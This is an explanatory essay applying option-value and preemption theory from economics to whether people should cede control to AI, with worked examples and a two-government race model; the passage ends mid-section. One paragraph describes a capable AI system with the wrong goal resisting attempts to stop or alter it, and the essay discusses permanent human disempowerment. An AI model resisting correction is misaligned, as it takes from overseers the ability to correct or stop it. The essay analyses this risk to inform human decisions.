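# Competition and the option value of keeping human control over AI

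## Why is it worth waiting before handing control to AI?

The option value of waiting is what a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible choice until more information arrives. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to study wild land, where a dam or canal destroys something nobody can rebuild. In the 1980s they applied it to companies deciding when to invest in a factory. It also applies to artificial intelligence, because AI systems may take over many decisions that people make today, and some of those handovers may be impossible to reverse. Anyone who expects to understand the systems better in a few years has a reason to wait, even if handing over control already looks like a good bet.

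The reason for waiting is easiest to see with one decision-maker and no rivals. Nobody else can hand control to AI first, and the choice will still be available next year. Adding a rival changes the result a good deal.

### Delegation that people can undo, and delegation that they cannot

Most delegation to machines is easy to reverse. A company that lets software choose its suppliers can go back to choosing them itself next quarter, provided the people who used to do the job still work there. Ceding control, by contrast, means giving AI systems decisions that would be very hard or impossible for people to take back.

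*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines the extreme case, permanent disempowerment, as people losing both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control is enough. As long as people keep effective decision rights, replacements for the AI system and institutions able to revise the arrangement, they have only delegated control.

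Waiting can be valuable even when a decision is only partly irreversible. Pindyck (1990) points out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that a steel plant can produce only steel, so its owner cannot recover the money if demand for steel falls. Trucks and office computers have many possible buyers, but even new ones resell for well below their purchase price. Both kinds of purchase are irreversible to some extent, so a buyer who is unsure can gain by waiting.

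Delegation to AI could become hard to undo partly because people lose the skills they hand over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how firms and workers stop investing in a human ability once they expect machines to take it over, so the ability starts to decay before the machines arrive. A ministry that dismissed its analysts would have to hire and train new ones to reverse the decision, and after a generation there might be nobody left to train them.

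Dependence is a second, less visible route. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that lived off taxes on AI profits and policed itself with automated forces would need them much less. Its citizens might still vote, but they would have little leverage to demand their old role back. No single step has to look irreversible. Each act of delegation can be reasonable, even as together they weaken the institutions people would use to change course.

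The AI system itself may also resist correction. Staying in operation and holding resources are useful for many goals, so a capable system pursuing the wrong goal might work against attempts to stop or alter it. Sienicki and Sienicki say this depends on the system and the constraints around it, and they do not infer that every capable AI would behave this way. Still, a decision-maker may not discover whether it can reverse a delegation until it tries.

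### Quasi-option value

The founding paper, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considers a planner who can develop a wild tract of land now, develop it later, or leave it alone. Development is permanent, and the planner does not yet know how valuable the wild land will prove but will know more later. Standard cost-benefit analysis at the time replaced the unknown future benefits with their expected value and approved the project if the total was positive. Arrow and Fisher showed that this procedure is biased towards developing now, because it omits the value of being able to learn before choosing. They called this value *quasi-option value*. Claude Henry published much the same idea in the same year.

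The definition is short. Write $B_1$ for the second-period benefit if the land ends up developed and $B_0$ for the benefit if it stays wild, both unknown today. Then, for a planner who has not developed in the first period,

$$\text{quasi-option value} = E[\max(B_0, B_1)] - \max(E[B_0],\, E[B_1])$$

where $E$ means the expected value. The first term belongs to a planner who will see the true benefits and then pick the better use. The second belongs to one who must pick now, on averages. The difference is never negative, since a planner who chooses after seeing the facts does at least as well in every case as one who chose blind. None of this requires any dislike of risk. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, tied the idea to a familiar one from decision theory, the value of information. Quasi-option value is the value of information to someone who has not yet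 taken the irreversible step.

In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) calculate the value of waiting in a partly hypothetical case. Breeders hoped to develop a cheaper crop from a perennial wild relative of maize found in a remote mountain range in Mexico. Under the example's assumptions, developing the plant's habitat had expected future benefits of $3.1 billion, compared with less than $0.8 billion for preserving it. Quasi-option value, the value of being able to learn more before deciding, was still $0.33 billion. Developing at once therefore made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than $0.33 billion, whereas a planner who ignored the chance to learn would have gone ahead for any immediate advantage.

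Waiting has option value only if the step is irreversible or costly to reverse, information arrives in the meantime, and the decision-maker is still free to act on it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that the last two conditions depend on each other, since postponing is valuable only if the decision-maker learns from it, and learning is valuable only if they can still postpone.

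### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering whether to cede control of some large domain to an AI system. The system is trustworthy with probability 0.6, and ceding control then yields 100, in whatever units one likes. Otherwise ceding control costs 80, for good. Keeping control yields 0. Ceding now is worth

$$0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 80 = 28$$

which is positive, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours going ahead.

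Now let the government wait one period, and suppose it learns in that time whether the system is trustworthy. If it is, the government cedes control. If it is not, the government keeps control and loses nothing. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a benefit one period away counts for 90% of the same benefit today. Waiting is worth

$$0.9 \times (0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 0) = 54$$

The government gains 26 by waiting, which is the quasi-option value of 28.8 minus a loss of 2.8 from delay. Delay without learning would reduce the gamble's value from 28 to 25.2. The quasi-option value is the gain from being able to act on what the government learns while it waits.

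Economists have sometimes treated those two numbers as one. Fisher argued that quasi-option value is equivalent to the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for company investments, which here is the net gain of 26. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the two are equal only in special cases. Under Traeger's decision rule, a decision-maker adds the quasi-option value (28.8) to the value of being able to cede later without having learned anything (25.2), and postpones if the sum exceeds the value of ceding now. Here the sum is 54 and the value of ceding now is 28, so the rule favors postponing.

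Changing one assumption at a time shows how much rests on each of the three conditions.

| Change to the example | Ceding now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 54 | Wait |
| The government can recover the whole loss | 60 | 54 | Cede now |
| No information arrives | 28 | 25.2 | Cede now |
| Information arrives, but the government must cede next period regardless | 28 | 25.2 | Cede now |
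| The information comes from a test that is right 80% of the time | 28 | 37.4 | Wait |

The result also depends on how likely the system is to be trustworthy. Ceding control now has a positive expected value once that probability passes about 44%, but it beats waiting only above about 89%. Between those figures, the government would do better to wait, even though ceding control passes the ordinary test of having a positive expected value.

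The last row of the table is the most realistic, since no test shows for certain whether an AI system is trustworthy. With these payoffs, a test that is right about 69% of the time is accurate enough to justify the delay. But the required accuracy depends on the size of the possible loss. With a perfect test, that size does not affect the value of waiting, because the government never suffers the loss. An 80% test, however, passes one in five untrustworthy systems. If the permanent loss were above 600 instead of 80, the government should keep control even after a favourable result, so it would gain nothing by waiting for that test.

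### How large must the benefit be?

Real decisions rarely have just two dates. A decision-maker can wait, reassess and wait again as the expected benefit rises and falls. The theory of *real options* treats this kind of investment opportunity like a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. To *exercise* the option is to take the irreversible step, and the *trigger* is the level of expected benefit at which the decision-maker should stop waiting and do so.

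McDonald and Siegel (1982) derived the trigger in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, and Dixit and Pindyck (1994) made the approach standard in *Investment under Uncertainty*. Let $V$ be the present value of the benefits from taking the step today and $I$ the unrecoverable cost. In McDonald and Siegel's opening example, a canal through the Everglades, $I$ includes the lost parkland as well as the digging. For ceding control, $I$ would have to include whatever people permanently give up by no longer being able to decide.

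The model assumes that $V$ moves at random, in proportion to its size, around a steady trend. Below the trigger, the option to exercise is worth $aV^{\beta}$, where $a$ and $\beta$ are constants. Two conditions then fix the trigger $V^*$. At that point the option must be worth exactly what exercise brings, $V^* - I$. It must also be changing in value at the same rate as the exercise payoff, since otherwise the holder could do better by moving a little earlier or later. Solving the two together gives

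$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1}\, I$$

with

$$\beta = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

Here $r$ is the risk-free interest rate and $\sigma$ is the volatility, meaning how widely $V$ swings in a year. The *payout rate*, $\delta$, measures how much one gives up each year by waiting. Pindyck compares it to the rent on an apartment building. Someone who holds an option to buy the building profits if its price rises, but the owner collects the rent. The higher the rent relative to the price, the more the option holder gives up by waiting. For AI, the rent would be the yearly benefit that a trustworthy system would already be delivering if people had let it.

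Because $\beta$ is greater than 1, the trigger is always above the cost. Pindyck's standard case has an interest rate of 4%, a payout rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%. The first fraction in the formula for $\beta$ is then zero, the square root is 1.5, and $\beta$ is 2. This gives a trigger of $2I$, so the decision-maker should wait until the benefit is twice the cost. When the benefit only equals the cost, an ordinary calculation would put the project's value at zero, but the right to wait is worth a quarter of the cost.

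The multiple moves a good deal with the inputs. Keeping the interest rate at 4%, the formula gives:

| Volatility | Payout rate | Trigger, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2.0 |
| 30% | 4% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 2% | 3.4 |
| 20% | 8% | 1.4 |

The trigger, the benefit needed to justify going ahead, rises with uncertainty and falls as the losses from waiting grow. A decision-maker who gave up nothing by waiting would never go ahead, however good the project looked. If waiting meant forgoing benefits at an enormous rate (a very high payout rate), the choice would in effect be between now and never, and the decision-maker should go ahead as soon as the benefit exceeded the cost.

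It would be a mistake to apply the factor of two to AI. It follows from figures that Pindyck chose for ordinary investment projects, where an analyst can often estimate the risk from the prices of traded assets. Pindyck notes that where no such asset exists, theory does not settle even the right discount rate, and it is hard to think of a traded asset whose price tracks the trustworthiness of an AI system. The model also assumes a benefit that drifts up and down indefinitely and never falls below zero, whereas the safety of putting an AI system in charge is more like a hidden fact that may come out all at once, and badly. The two-period example, though crude, may fit that situation better. The direction of the result still applies to AI, in that an irreversible step should have to do better than break even.

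### What waiting costs, and when it gains nothing

These arguments don't justify waiting forever. Arrow and Fisher wrote that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken"; it is a drawback to weigh against the benefits. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) wrote that one should invest when the loss from deferring exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring. In the worked example, delay reduces the benefit by 10%, and what the government learns is worth more than that. If delay reduced the benefit by more than about 53%, for example because people were dying of diseases that the system could cure, ceding control at once would be the better choice even with a 40% chance of permanent loss.

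Waiting also has no benefit if nobody learns anything in the meantime, and people may not learn much just by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish information that a decision-maker can get without taking the step from information that comes only from taking it. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a plant while its habitat stands, so the case for waiting applies in full. An oil company has to drill to learn whether there is oil under the seabed, which strengthens the case for doing at least some drilling. Questions about AI probably include both kinds. Researchers can test a system's honesty and competence while people still have the power to overrule it. It is much harder to find out in advance how the same system would behave once nobody could overrule it, and even a long delay might bring little progress on that question.

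For ordinary business uses of AI, a small trial is often a good alternative to either committing now or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a single firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. A pilot costs money and earns no operating income, but it builds skills that the firm cannot acquire by watching from outside. It is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of those skills exceeds its cost. Tewari, who works at an investment firm, also finds that faster progress in AI can be a reason to commit later, because a firm that installs today's system may capture only part of next year's improvement, while a firm that has waited can get all of it.

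In this model, the firm can abandon the pilot at any time and can lose no more than the pilot cost. A trial handover of real authority to AI would count as a form of waiting only if it met both conditions, and lost skills or growing dependence could remove them without anyone having decided to end the trial. Handing over control by degrees also complicates the theory, because Hanemann found that some of the conclusions about option value need modifying when the decision-maker can choose how far to go instead of all or nothing. A small trial also has to teach lessons that still hold at full scale, and Tewari regards the advice to "start small" as incomplete until someone has shown that they do.

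## How does a rival who can move first destroy the value of waiting?

The results so far assume that the choice will still be available next year. A contract guarantees this for a financial option, but most real opportunities have no such guarantee. Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, give the example of a good site for a shop. A company can open there only until a competitor does, so if it waits for better information, it may lose the site.

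Each rival therefore has a reason to move earlier than it would alone. Economists call this *preemption*. Because each expects the other to do the same, both want to move earlier still. Game theorists have worked out where this stops and how much of the value of waiting remains at that point.

### A race between two firms

Fudenberg and Tirole set out the basic game in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). Two identical firms can each adopt a new technology once and cannot reverse the decision. Nothing is uncertain, and the only reason to wait is that the technology gets cheaper every year. The firm that adopts first, the *leader*, has the technology to itself until the other firm, the *follower*, adopts it.

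Steg (2018), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, plots this game for one set of numbers. The amounts of money here are the paper's multiplied by a thousand. Adopting costs 1,000 today, and the price falls by about 8% a year. A sole user earns 30 a year, and two users earn 12 each. The interest rate is 2%.

Once the leader has adopted, the follower loses 12 in profit for each year it delays. But each year's delay saves it about 10% of the current price, 8% because the technology gets cheaper and 2% because the firm earns another year's interest on its money. The follower should adopt when the loss equals the saving, which happens at a price of 120. The price takes 26.5 years to fall that far. Discounted to today, the follower's profit minus the price of adopting is 283, no matter when the leader adopted, as long as it was before year 26.5.

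The leader makes the same comparison, except that each year of delay costs it 30. Its ideal price is therefore 300. The price reaches that level in year 15, which is also when a firm with no rival would choose to adopt. The table shows the value of each position by the year of first adoption.

| First adoption | Leading | Following | Both adopting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 185 | 283 | −116 |
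| Year 7.2 | 283 | 283 | 33 |
| Year 10 | 331 | 283 | 123 |
| Year 15 | 358 | 283 | 221 |
| Year 26.5 | 283 | 283 | 283 |

Suppose firm A plans to adopt in year 15. Firm B can let A lead and get 283, or adopt just before A and get almost 358. If B goes first, A's best response is to wait until year 26.5, which gives B a long monopoly. A can foresee this, so it plans to adopt slightly before B's new date. B then has a reason to go slightly before that. *Real Options in an Asymmetric Duopoly* (Pawlina and Kort, 2004) describes the same reasoning, with each firm undercutting the other by a tiny amount.

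The undercutting ends at about year 7.2, when leading and following are both worth 283. Before then, a firm would rather let its rival go first. So one firm adopts in year 7.2 and the other in year 26.5. In this outcome, called *rent equalisation*, competition to be first uses up the whole advantage of being first.

The leader pays about 560 for technology that it would have bought for 300 if no rival had threatened to buy first. Buying early costs the leader 76, and the follower gains nothing, since it gets 283 either way. A firm with no rival would make 888. Most of the gap between that and 283 comes from sharing the market, which would lower the firms' earnings even without a race, and only 76 comes from buying early.

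Fudenberg and Tirole found that rent equalisation need not hold with more than two firms. Schmidt-Dengler has since studied a race among any finite number of firms. In that race, the firms that invest late may compete so hard with each other that the earlier ones have no reason to preempt, because a firm gains little from beating the next one if others will invest straight afterwards. Two or more firms then invest at the same moment.

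### Why firms that commit to a date do not race

The answer is different in an earlier model, from Reinganum (1981), *On the Diffusion of New Technology*. Firms in this model also weigh the profit they lose by waiting against the falling cost of adoption, but each firm chooses its adoption date at the outset and must keep to it, whatever its rival does.

With the same numbers, one firm can commit to year 15 and the other to year 26.5, and neither has a reason to change its plan. If the later firm switched to a date just before year 15, its rival would still adopt in year 15, so the later firm would gain only a moment of monopoly and its payoff would fall from 283 to about 222. In Fudenberg and Tirole's game, the same move keeps the rival out for more than eleven years.

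Preemption is profitable only if moving first changes what the rival does next. Fudenberg and Tirole doubted that firms could commit to adoption dates in advance, as Reinganum assumed. A firm that had planned to adopt in year 15 would do better to wait longer if its rival adopted in year 14. If the rival knows this, the firm's plan won't deter it from adopting first.

### Adding uncertainty

The firms in Fudenberg and Tirole's model know exactly how the price will fall, so they learn nothing by waiting. Frank Smets added uncertainty in 1991, in a model of two firms deciding whether to move production to a country with lower costs. Steven Grenadier applied the idea to property developers in 1996. In these models demand rises and falls at random, so a firm acts when demand reaches a certain level instead of on a set date.

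Huisman and colleagues consider two firms that could each enter a new market at an unrecoverable cost $I$ of 100. Let $Y$ be current demand. A firm earns $0.75Y$ a year while it is alone in the market and $0.5Y$ once both are in. The interest rate is 5%, the volatility of demand is 10%, and the payout rate $\delta$ is 3.5%. The constant $\beta$ from the single-firm theory is then about 2.32, so a firm with no rival should wait until the benefits are 1.76 times the cost.

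The follower is in exactly that position, because nobody can beat it any more. Its trigger, $Y_F$, is 12.32. Below that level, the values of following and of leading at once are

$$F(Y) = \left(\frac{0.5\,Y_F}{\delta} - I\right)\left(\frac{Y}{Y_F}\right)^{\beta}$$

$$L(Y) = \frac{0.75\,Y}{\delta} - I - \frac{0.25\,Y_F}{\delta}\left(\frac{Y}{Y_F}\right)^{\beta}$$

The factor $(Y/Y_F)^{\beta}$ is today's value of one unit of money received when demand first reaches the follower's trigger. The follower's value is its eventual profit, discounted for the wait. The leader pays the cost and earns a monopoly income straight away, and the last term subtracts the income it will lose when the follower arrives.

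As before, the race stops where the two values are equal. That happens at a demand of 6.26.

| Demand | What happens there | Gain from investing at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Leading breaks even | 0 |
| 6.3 | The first of two racing firms invests | 16 |
| 8.2 | A firm with no rival invests | 76 |
| 12.3 | The follower invests | 76 |

A firm with no rival would wait until the investment was worth 76 more than it cost, but a firm threatened by a rival would wait only until it was worth 16 more.

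Huisman and colleagues conclude that competition "partly erodes" the value of the option to wait. The size of the loss can be measured by comparing the racing firms with a firm that is certain to go first but will face a follower later. When demand is 5.2, investing at once would gain nothing, so the whole value of the leader's position comes from being able to wait. That position is worth 14.6 to the firm with the guaranteed lead and 10.4 to each racing firm, so a racing firm keeps about 70% of the value. When demand reaches 6.26, a racing firm has to invest, giving up the further 6.4 that the firm with the guaranteed lead could still gain by waiting until demand reaches 8.2.

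Some value survives because the follower, the firm that loses the race, can still enter the market later, when it chooses. At a demand of 6.26, that prospect is worth 15.8, so no firm will lead for less. If the follower's prospects were worth nothing, the race would continue until leading was worth nothing too, and the firms would invest as soon as they could break even.

*Real Options and Strategic Competition* (Boyer, Gravel and Lasserre, 2004), a survey of this research, describes a 1999 model by Huisman and Kort in which investing can be a firm's best choice even though its net present value is negative. The firms in the model already profit from an older technology, and a firm that lets its rival invest first loses some of those profits. Investing at a loss can be better than letting the rival go first and losing more.

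### Collisions and building booms

So far, the firms have started at a low level of demand and watched it rise. If demand is already above the preemption trigger when the opportunity appears, both want to lead at once. Huisman and colleagues calculate that at a demand of 8, leading is worth 39, following 28, and investing together only 14. In equilibrium, each firm invests immediately with some probability. Both invest at once 28% of the time, in a market with room for only one of them, and each firm's expected payoff is 28, no better than if it had agreed to follow.

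Tossing a coin to decide who leads would keep both firms from investing at once, but Huisman and colleagues doubt that the firms could enforce the result. Neither would agree to follow without compensation, and the leader has no reason to pay once it has invested.

Fear of preemption can make bad news trigger investment. In Grenadier's property model, two developers own old buildings and could replace them with better ones. When demand is fairly high, neither gains by building first, because the other would start building immediately. If demand then falls, the second developer would wait, which gives the first an advantage. Both therefore rush to build, causing a construction boom in a downturn.

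### Unequal rivals, and some evidence

Rent equalisation depends on the rivals being alike. Pawlina and Kort give one firm a lower investment cost, and find that this firm only has to invest just before its rival would be willing to lead. It therefore keeps some of the advantage of going first. If the rival's cost is high enough, the low-cost firm can ignore the threat and wait for its own preferred trigger. Raising the high-cost firm's costs further can make that firm better off, because the low-cost firm can then safely wait, which delays the competition the high-cost firm faces.

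Firms often don't know how strong their rivals are. In Lambrecht and Perraudin's *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*, each firm has to guess its competitors' costs, and the best trigger for investing can lie anywhere between the break-even level and the level a monopolist would choose. How long a firm waits depends on how likely it thinks a competitor is to invest first, so it may hurry to beat a rival who poses no threat.

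There is some evidence that real investors behave this way. In *Irreversible Investment, Real Options, and Competition*, Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2006) found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the volatility of returns cut property developers' probability of investing by 13%, as one would expect if developers value the option to wait. But they also found that risks specific to a project no longer delayed it when there were more potential competitors nearby, which they read as support for models in which competition erodes option value. Property development is very different from AI, though.

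### How fast does the value shrink as rivals multiply?

A firm usually does not invest just once. It can add a little capacity at a time, and so can its competitors. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, studied an industry of this kind and found that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting. Let $n$ be the number of identical firms, and $\gamma$ the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The option premium, meaning how far the value of a new unit of capacity exceeds its cost when firms choose to build it, is

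$$\text{option premium} = \frac{1}{n\gamma - 1}$$

With $\gamma$ at 1.5, this gives:

| Number of firms | Option premium |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 7% |

A monopolist waits to build new capacity until it is worth three times its cost, while ten competing firms build when it is worth only 7% more than its cost. New capacity lowers the price of everything the industry sells. A monopolist bears that whole loss, but a firm with a tenth of the market bears only a tenth of it, so it has much less reason to wait.

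Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, showed that Grenadier's result leaves out preemption, where a firm invests early to get in before its rivals. His firms follow *open-loop* strategies, which means each commits at the start to an investment plan that responds to demand but ignores what the other firms build. As Novy-Marx (2009) points out in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, a firm has to keep to its plan even if a rival has built so much that further investment would lose money. Grenadier makes the same assumption as Reinganum, but in a model with uncertainty.

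Back and Paulsen then let the firms react to each other. If one firm builds early, the price falls and the others delay their own plans, so the early firm takes some of the growth they were waiting for. Back and Paulsen proved that, with a linear demand curve, a firm gains by doing this, so Grenadier's plans are no longer an equilibrium. They also found an equilibrium in which every firm builds as soon as new capacity breaks even, which makes the option premium zero. This can happen with only two firms, for which Grenadier's formula gives a premium of 50%.

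Back and Paulsen said they did not know how to define the game fully once firms could react at every instant, and left open whether other equilibria existed. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) defined it for two firms. If both follow the simplest kind of rule and build whenever the price passes a fixed level, the only equilibrium is the one with no option premium, which Steg calls a "preemption trap". More responsive rules can also support equilibria in which rivals wait. Grenadier's table is therefore a good guide to what happens when firms share a market, but it doesn't measure the effect of fearing that a rival may build first.

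Competition may still leave some delay in place when the premium is zero. Paulsen (2012), in *Essays in Equilibrium Finance*, notes that even perfectly competitive firms wait for a higher price when demand is more volatile. They know that new competitors will enter whenever prices are good, which caps their profits, while nothing protects them when prices are bad. They therefore need a higher price at the start just to break even on average, and no firm gains by waiting beyond that point.

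### Two rivals deciding whether to cede control

In the worked example, ceding control to an AI system immediately was worth 28 to a single government, and waiting a period to learn whether the system was trustworthy was worth 54. Now suppose two governments face the same choice, with the same 0.6 probability that the system is trustworthy.

If the system is trustworthy, the government that cedes control first takes the whole benefit of 100, and the other gets nothing. If both cede control at the same time, they get 50 each. If the system is not trustworthy, both suffer the permanent loss of 80, whichever one moved. If neither moves now, both learn next period whether the system is trustworthy, and the discount factor is still 0.9.

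Each government then faces these expected payoffs:

| | The rival waits | The rival moves now |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 27 | −32 |
| **Move now** | 28 | −2 |

If both governments wait, they cede control together next period only if the system has proved trustworthy, so each expects $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 50 = 27$. A government that moves alone faces the same gamble as in the original example, worth 28. If both move, each expects $0.6 \times 50 - 0.4 \times 80 = -2$. A government that waits while its rival moves cannot gain the benefit but still has a 40% chance of losing 80, so it expects $-0.4 \times 80 = -32$.

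Whatever its rival does, each government does better by moving now. It gains 1 by moving if the rival waits and 30 if the rival moves. So both move and each ends up with −2, although each would have had 27 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two players who each act sensibly and both end up worse off.

The information is as valuable as before. If both governments waited, they would have 54 between them, the same as the single government had. But neither can get its half unless the other also waits. Once either one moves, the two together expect to lose 4, because the loss now falls on both. A single decision-maker who counted both governments' losses would refuse to cede control now even if there were nothing to learn by waiting.

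These payoffs are harsher than those in the investment models. There, the race stopped because the follower could still invest later, and a firm would rather do that than lead too early. Here, the government that comes second gets no benefit and cannot escape the loss. If $p$ is the probability that the system is trustworthy, leading is worth $100p$ more than being left behind, so a government would never prefer to let its rival go first, however little it trusted the system. This result depends on the winner taking everything and could change if the prize were shared.

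When its rival waits, a government gains only 1 by moving instead of waiting, so a small change in the numbers can make waiting the better choice. A government with a rival does better by moving now, whatever the rival does, once the system is more than about 59% likely to be trustworthy, compared with 89% for a single government.

Below 59%, each government would rather wait if it is confident the other will too. At 50%, for example, waiting together is worth 22.5 to each, while moving alone is worth only 10. But a government that expects its rival to move should move too, because doing so cuts its expected loss from 40 to 15.

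## When does waiting keep its value despite competition?

In the race between the two governments, a government gains by moving first because the other has no time to respond. Suppose instead that each can see the other cede control and do the same before either has won the prize. A government that moves first then expects −2, the same as when both move together, instead of 28. Waiting together is still worth 27 to each, so neither has a reason to move first as long as it trusts the other to wait.

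Economists have found several conditions under which waiting keeps its value despite competition, but nearly all of them come from theory. The evidence from property markets, laboratory experiments and scientific research mostly shows people hurrying when they have rivals.

### Holding back so as not to start a race

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, firms race to adopt a technology until leading is worth no more than following. But if a firm gains little enough by preempting its rival, there is also an equilibrium in which both wait and adopt the technology together at a late date.

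The firms in the earlier adoption example earned nothing until they adopted. Suppose instead that each already earns 9 a year from an older technology, and that both lose this income as soon as either adopts the new one. The other numbers stay the same, so a sole user of the new technology earns 30 a year and two users earn 12 each.

| What the firms do | Year of adoption | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|
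| Both wait | 43.8 | 500 |
| One breaks ranks at the best moment | 19.5, then 26.5 | 489 for the leader, 428 for the follower |
| They race | 7.2, then 26.5 | 343 |

A firm that stops waiting and adopts in year 19.5 pays 210 for technology that would cost only 30 in year 43.8. It earns 30 a year instead of 9, but only for seven years, because its rival then adopts too. After that, both earn 12 a year, only 3 more than before. Adopting early is therefore slightly less profitable than waiting. If the old technology earned 8 a year instead of 9, adopting early would be more profitable, and the race to adopt first would be the only outcome left.

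Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, found the same kind of restraint in a setting where it seems much less likely. Two firms decide when to start research on a patent that only one can win. The patent's value changes randomly over time. A firm that has started research has a constant chance per year, $h$, of making the discovery, so starting first doesn't guarantee the patent. If the leader has found nothing by the time the follower starts, their chances from then on are equal.

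Once the leader is at work, the follower risks losing the patent every year it waits. This makes its option to wait less valuable, so it starts sooner. If the patent's value has no upward or downward trend, the value at which the follower starts, and the value at which two firms would start together if they agreed on a common date, are

$$P_{\text{follower}} = \frac{\beta_h}{\beta_h - 1}\cdot\frac{r+2h}{h}\,K \qquad P_{\text{together}} = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1}\cdot\frac{r+2h}{h}\,K$$

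Here $K$ is the cost of the research and $r$ is the interest rate. The second fraction, multiplied by $K$, is the patent value at which research breaks even when both firms are doing it. The constant $\beta$ comes from the single-firm theory, and $\beta_h$ is the same constant recalculated with $r+h$ in place of $r$. Because $\beta_h$ is larger than $\beta$, the first fraction is smaller and the follower reacts sooner.

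With an interest rate of 4%, a volatility of 40% and a 5% yearly chance of discovery, the formulas in Weeds's model give these triggers, as multiples of the research cost:

| | First project starts | Second project starts |
|---|---|---|
| The firms race | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| One firm with no rival | 6.7 | – |
| Both firms wait | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| One owner runs both projects | 7.3 | 15.7 |

A firm in this position may wait longer than it would with no rival, because investing starts the patent race and both firms would rather start late. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one tries to break away near the end. A race would start when the patent is worth 3.2 times the research cost. At that point, each firm's position is worth 0.55 times the research cost if both wait and 0.41 times if they race.

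Waiting together is an equilibrium only if no firm would ever do better by going first. Weeds found numerically that this is more likely when the patent's value is more volatile, discovery is slower, or the interest rate is higher. In the example, either cutting the volatility to 20% or raising the chance of discovery to 20% a year leaves the race as the only equilibrium. If discovery were almost immediate, the leader would take everything and would start as soon as research broke even.

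Even when firms could both wait, they could also end up racing, because a firm that expects its rival to start early has a reason to get in first. Weeds follows Fudenberg and Tirole in arguing that firms will settle on the outcome that is best for both, and calls a race in these conditions "somewhat irrational". That argument is easier to accept for two companies that know each other's costs than for two governments that distrust each other, because waiting together requires each side to believe that the other also prefers to wait and will act on that preference.

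The rivals' delay is not ideal either. A single owner of both projects would start one well before the patent value reached 10.4 and hold the other in reserve, while the two rivals wait a long time and then start together. A joint venture could follow the single owner's plan. Where the firms would otherwise race, it would start research later than they would, whereas Weeds points out that competition authorities usually ask joint ventures to show that they will make investments that would not otherwise happen yet.

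The result also assumes that a head start brings no lasting advantage. Weeds notes that if research became more productive with experience, the leader would stay ahead and firms would have a stronger incentive to preempt. A shortage of skilled workers would also favour the firm that hired first.

### Rivals who are not evenly matched

Pawlina and Kort's low-cost firm could ignore a weak enough rival and wait for its own preferred moment. A head start may have a similar effect. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small lead can keep its rivals out of a patent race. This happens when a firm that is behind can't leapfrog the leader, meaning that it can't become the one with the shorter expected time to discovery. Competing is then pointless, and the race turns into a monopoly,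 which can proceed at its own pace. If leapfrogging is possible, both firms have a reason to keep going.

A small lead can produce either little competition or a vigorous race, depending on how easily the follower could overtake the leader. The leader also has to know how far behind its rivals are, because it will hurry for no reason if it overestimates them.

Waiting can also keep its value when rivals sell different things. Bulan and colleagues summarise a model by Robert Novy-Marx in which competition does not reduce the value of the option to develop property. No two locations are perfect substitutes, and developers give up different amounts when they build, because some sites already hold a profitable building and others are nearly worthless. A developer who would have to demolish a good building has little reason to hurry when someone builds on an empty lot across the street, because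 nobody else can take the opportunity to redevelop that developer's site.

For AI, this condition would hold where one organisation could hand over control without reducing another's opportunity. Two hospitals in different cities could each wait to see whether an AI system was reliable without losing much to the other. Two governments competing for a single strategic advantage would be much more like the firms in a patent race.

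### When it pays to go second

All the races so far give the leader an advantage. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) studies two firms that would each rather enter second. The leader learns a new market from scratch and pays an entry cost $K_1$. The follower can copy what worked and avoid what failed, so it pays only $K_2$, at most half as much. The leader has the whole market until the follower enters, and then they split it equally.

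Because entry is so cheap for the follower, it enters immediately after the leader, which never gets to enjoy a monopoly. Each firm therefore hopes that the other will go first. Game theorists call this a *war of attrition*: a contest that the more patient side wins. Below a certain level of market profit, neither firm enters. Above it, each enters at random, with a chance per year of

$$\lambda = \frac{X/2 - rK_1}{K_1 - K_2}$$

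where $X$ is the yearly profit of the whole market. The top of the fraction is what a firm loses per year by staying out, namely its half of the profit minus the interest on the leader's entry cost. The bottom is what it saves if the other firm goes first.

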